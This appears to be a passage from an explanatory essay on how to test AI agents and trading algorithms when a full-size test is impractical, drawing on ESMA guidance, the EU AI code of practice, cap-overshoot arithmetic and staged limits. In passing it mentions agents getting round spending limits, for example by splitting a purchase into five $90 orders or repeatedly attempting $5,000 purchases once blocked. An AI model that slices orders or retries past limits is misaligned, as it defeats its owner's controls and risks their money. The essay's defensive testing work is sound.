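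ESMA repeats the doubling rule but applies it less strictly to trading volume than to the number of messages. It regards a doubled number of messages as fairly easy to test, whereas testing a doubled trading volume means following orders from creation to post-trade processing. A firm therefore needs only "a reasonable level of assurance" that it can handle the doubled volume. This is understandable, but Citigroup had tested its systems one at a time, and the trading-volume test is closer to what it lacked.

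The guidance is stricter about individual limits. Firms should test them before use, after any major change to the software that contains them, and after an incident or market change that casts doubt on them. They should also set thresholds from data, record their reasons and count how often each limit triggers. Such a count could have drawn attention to limits as loose as Merrill Lynch's. But a count of zero can mean either that nobody made a mistake or that the threshold was too high to catch one. Merrill's 200 or more requests to cancel trades would have shown that its thresholds were too high.

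ESMA also says that a trader must not be able to override a hard limit or get round it by slicing a blocked order into smaller ones. Firms should apply limits to the whole order and to each slice, and keep a running total in case the software goes on sending slices after the order is complete. These checks address the kinds of failure seen in the purchasing agent's five $90 orders and Knight's runaway router. For soft limits, ESMA recommends an override that takes some effort, such as typing the order's details again. Citigroup's trader would then have had to enter 58 million units a second time, and might have noticed the mistake.

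Neither regulation mentions AI. ESMA recommends that firms cover their use of AI in the yearly self-assessment and be able to explain how it affects trading decisions. It also recommends that firms set limits that allow for the full range of signals an AI system might send to the trading software. This is sounder than basing them on past peaks, since a model can produce a signal it has never produced before, but nobody can list everything a model might do. The law firm CMS points out in *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* that many AI tools may not be explainable in the way ESMA expects.

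ESMA's list of changes that may call for a new test includes retraining a machine-learning component and using an algorithm in a new market. ESMA also warns that many small adjustments can add up to a large untested change. An agent's owner has the same problem when the provider updates the model every few weeks.

### AI rules that ask for a match but set no ratio

The EU's AI Act has a voluntary code that developers of the most advanced general-purpose models can follow to meet their obligations. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) asks them to do the following when they evaluate a model for serious risks:

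- Give the model the kind of harness and tools that it will have in expected use.
- Put at least as much skill into drawing out its abilities as the people likely to misuse it would.
- Adjust computing power, rate limits and tools so that the test doesn't understate what the model can do.
- Provide "adequate compute budgets" for long runs, parallel runs and repeats, and enough staff to find bugs and refusals that lower the score.

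The code also suggests that developers document how the test environment differs from real use. A developer who followed all this would avoid several of the mistakes in the benchmark studies, such as the 500-token limit that cut off Claude's replies. But the code doesn't specify a token budget, a number of runs or a multiple of expected use. Its only figure for the size of an evaluation is at least 20 business days, given as an example of enough time for most tests.

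The main text of the code, in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, similarly lets developers decide the details. They must leave a safety margin in case tests understate a model's abilities, but they choose its size. They also choose when to run extra, lighter tests, and may base this on how much computing the model uses when it runs. A developer could promise to test again each time the largest token budget on offer doubles, but the code doesn't require it.

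The code's rules on protecting models from theft describe an attacker as a group of about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. Evaluators could use the same figures. AISI's cyber tests cost about $10 for a run of up to 50 million tokens, so even a tenth of that budget would pay for roughly 10,000 runs, which makes a test with five attempts per task small by comparison.

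Some evaluations already go in this direction. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares developers' reports with the code, lists flexible token limits in cyber evaluations as an example.

There is a good argument for leaving the number out. If the code had fixed a budget of 2.5 million tokens in 2025, developers could have met it in 2026 with tests that AISI found far too short for many models. A multiple of expected use would stay useful for longer because it rises with use. For example, the code could require developers to test at the largest token budget they let customers set, which an outsider could check. The word "adequate" lets the developer, who also pays for the test, decide what is enough.

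The code doesn't cover most of the cases described so far. It applies to developers of the most advanced models, which its drafters expected to be only about 5 to 15 companies. A business that connects one of those models to its bank account or customer database gets no guidance from the code on how large a trial to run.

Guidance from 2026 doesn't appear to go further. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for comments on AI 800-2, a draft about automated benchmarks. The draft's practices are voluntary, as Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) notes. In August, NIST released a draft method that organisations can use to design their own evaluations, including those of agents. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) contrasts this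 method with "one-size-fits-all tests", so a fixed multiple would hardly suit it.

In July, government AI institutes from several countries published joint advice, NAAIMES (2026), that excludes evaluations of agents and adversarial tests of safeguards. For agents, it refers readers to NIST's AI 800-2 and to a protocol from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

### What a scaled-down test can preserve

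Without a rule, an owner has to work out what a small test will carry over. A spending cap is a good example because the arithmetic is simple. As with the cloud caps, the overshoot is the spending rate multiplied by the provider's delay. Suppose the live agent has a cap of $10,000, spends $500 a minute when it malfunctions, and uses a provider with a ten-minute delay. It goes $5,000 over, or 50% of the cap. The owner can't afford to test that and tries something smaller:

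| | Cap | Spending per minute | Time to reach the cap | Overshoot | Share of the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live use | $10,000 | $500 | 20 minutes | $5,000 | 50% |
| Both reduced 100-fold | $100 | $5 | 20 minutes | $50 | 50% |
| Slower agent | $100 | $0.50 | 200 minutes | $5 | 5% |
| Only the spending reduced | $10,000 | $5 | 33 hours | $50 | 0.5% |
| Cap reduced too far | $10 | $5 | 2 minutes | $50 | 500% |

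If the cap is *C*, the spending rate *r* and the delay *d*, the share in the last column is

overshoot / cap = *rd* / *C* = *d* / (*C*/*r*)

The agent takes a time of *C*/*r* to reach the cap, so the share depends only on how long the delay is compared with that time. If the cap and the spending rate are reduced by the same factor, the time stays at 20 minutes and the share at 50%. The owner therefore learns, for about $150, that the live cap will let the agent spend 50% more than the cap.

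Testing with the slower agent gives a misleading result, even though it looks more careful. An owner who sees a 5% overshoot may conclude that a small margin below the cap is enough. Leaving the cap at $10,000 and testing at $5 a minute is worse, because the agent won't reach the cap for 33 hours. In a four-hour test it would spend only $1,200, so the owner would learn nothing about the cap.

Even a well-proportioned test leaves some things out. Suppose each call costs $3.33, as it did for the accounting agent. A live agent spending $500 a minute makes 150 calls a minute, but a test agent spending $5 a minute makes only three every two minutes. The test then can't show whether the provider's billing slows down under load, or how many calls will still be in progress when the live agent's cap takes effect. If the owner can substitute a service that charges 3.3 cents a call, the test agent can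 make 150 calls a minute for the same $5, and only the price is smaller. The substitute has to go through the same billing system, though, or the billing delay may be different.

### Quantities that don't shrink with the test

The provider's delay lasts ten minutes whether the cap is $10 or $10,000. The owner can't shorten it to match a shorter test, which explains the 500% overshoot in the table. A lawmaker can shorten it, however. Under European Commission rules, European trading venues may take no more than five seconds to monitor their order limits, and trading firms must count every order towards their limits immediately. With a five-second delay, the accounting agent's overshoot would have been about $69 instead of more than $8,300.

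A context window also has a fixed size. The 5,000-email inbox in the earlier example was about 14 times the size of OpenClaw's compaction threshold. To match that ratio with the 25,000-token test inbox, the owner would have to lower the threshold to about 1,800 tokens, which can't work because the harness keeps about 20,000 tokens of recent messages unsummarised. Switching to a model with a much smaller window would trigger compaction sooner, but Lewis's coding agent solved far fewer tasks in a small window, so the owner would be testing a weaker agent.

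The number of prompts that it takes to tire an approver doesn't shrink either.

For quantities like these, the owner needs a full-size test with nothing valuable in it. A script can fill a test inbox with 5,000 made-up emails at almost no cost, so the main expense is the tokens the agent uses to read them. The emails have to vary, because a model can summarise 5,000 copies of one newsletter in a line, which leaves plenty of room for the owner's instructions. Trading venues can offer something similar called a testing symbol, a made-up security that firms use to test their algorithms. The European Commission requires venues to describe these securities in as much detail as real ones. Nasdaq's dummy auction was a test of this kind, but it wasn't full-size.

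### Lowering a limit until it triggers

If the owner can't make the test large enough to reach a limit, they can often lower the limit instead, as Klarna does. For the purchasing agent, the owner would lower the approval threshold in steps while the agent places its usual $20 orders.

Lowering the threshold in steps can reveal what the harness measures. Suppose an order with a listed price of $20 passes at thresholds of $30 and $25 but needs approval at $23. The harness must be counting something besides the listed price, such as a 20% sales tax that brings the total to $24. If tax is the cause, then with a live threshold of $100 the agent would need approval for anything listed above $83.33. A single test with a $10 threshold would have triggered the rule without showing that the harness counts more than the listed price.

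The method takes a few minutes and requires changing one setting. It also works for limits on repetition, which the European Commission's rules require of trading firms. After a set number of repeated executions, the firm's system shuts off until a designated person turns it back on. A tester can set that number to five and check that the sixth attempt fails.

Its main weakness is that the live threshold still needs a separate check, such as one real order just above $100 that the owner can return. A lowered limit also triggers in easy conditions, when only one order is in progress. And the method can't help with a failure like Nasdaq's, where there was no threshold to lower.

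### Emulating a large system on one computer

Engineers who build large databases can't lower a threshold to find out how 500 machines will behave together, and few have 500 machines to spare. *ScaleCheck* (Stuardo and colleagues, 2019) describes a way to run the software for hundreds of machines on one computer, to find bugs that appear only in large clusters. In one kind of bug, each machine recalculates which machine stores which data whenever a machine joins or leaves. If the time this takes grows with the cube of the number of machines, a cluster ten times larger needs 1,000 times as long. Machines busy with the calculation then stop responding to their neighbours, which mark them as failed.

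Hundreds of copies running on one computer compete for the processor, which slows every calculation. The researchers therefore recorded the result and duration of each heavy calculation in advance. During the test, the software paused for the recorded time and then used the stored result. Pausing takes almost no processing power, so hundreds of copies could pause at once and keep realistic timing. With this method, the researchers emulated up to 512 machines on a computer with 16 processor cores and found both known and new bugs in widely used storage systems.

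The emulation saves hardware, but engineers have to find the heavy calculations, check that each always gives the same result for the same input, and adapt the software to skip them. It also doesn't reproduce the delays and faults of a real network or of hundreds of separate disks.

The same idea could help test an agent's harness. The expensive step is the model's reply, so a tester could record replies with their timing and play them back through 1,000 copies of the agent. At AISI's $10 a run, 1,000 live agents would cost about $10,000, while replaying the recordings would cost very little. The replay could show whether a shared spending limit counts all the copies together, or whether an approval queue overflows. It can't show what live agents would do after the harness blocks an order, because recorded agents don't react.

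### Raising live limits in stages

Real use shows how an agent reacts, and its owner can keep the stakes low by starting with tight limits. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) looked at ten firms that trade with their own money and found that they introduced algorithms this way, slowly and in phases. Some began with small pilot trades that staff examined closely. Many repeated the full review when an algorithm entered a new market, even after years of use elsewhere. Some firms' simulations covered too few market conditions. The EU's code for AI developers also lists staged access as a possible safeguard, starting with vetted users and widening as evidence comes in.

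None of these sources explains how long a stage should last, but the rule of three gives a rough answer. After *n* orders without a failure, the failure rate could still be 3/*n*. If a failed order loses its full price, and the next limit is *L* dollars, the average loss per order could be up to 3*L*/*n*. An owner who accepts an average of $1 needs *n* = 3*L* clean orders before raising the limit to *L*. Counting only orders from the current stage, and assuming 50 orders a day, the move from $20 to $400 looks like this:

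| Current limit | Next limit | Clean orders needed first | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $40 | 120 | 2.4 |
| $40 | $80 | 240 | 4.8 |
| $80 | $160 | 480 | 9.6 |
| $160 | $320 | 960 | 19.2 |
| $320 | $400 | 1,200 | 24 |
| Total | | 3,000 | 60 |

Waiting two months is a real burden for a business that wants to use its agent now, and skipping the longest stages becomes more tempting the longer the agent's record stays clean. In return, the business can't lose more than the current limit on any single order.

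The calculation assumes that the agent fails no more often on larger orders than on smaller ones. That assumption does not hold when a limit or a change in behaviour lies between two stages. For example, the step from $80 to $160 crosses the $100 approval threshold, which no earlier order has reached. The owner should first test the approval rule with a lower threshold, or increase orders only to $110 and see whether the approval requests arrive.

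A stage can also hide what the agent would do with more freedom. If the harness blocks everything above $80, the log of completed orders shows no problem even if the agent keeps trying to spend $5,000. The owner has to read the blocked attempts as well.

An owner who also wants to raise the agent's running time, number of customers and token budget could easily face 20 stages. Raising several limits together saves time, but if something goes wrong, the owner may not know which increase caused it.

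An agent's permissions are harder to raise gradually than the amount of money it can spend. An agent either can delete the production database or it can't, and deleting it takes only one command. The owner can still start by giving the agent access to a single table or one customer's records, and test restoring from a backup before extending that access. For some permissions, the best final stage may be to have a person carry out the deletion.
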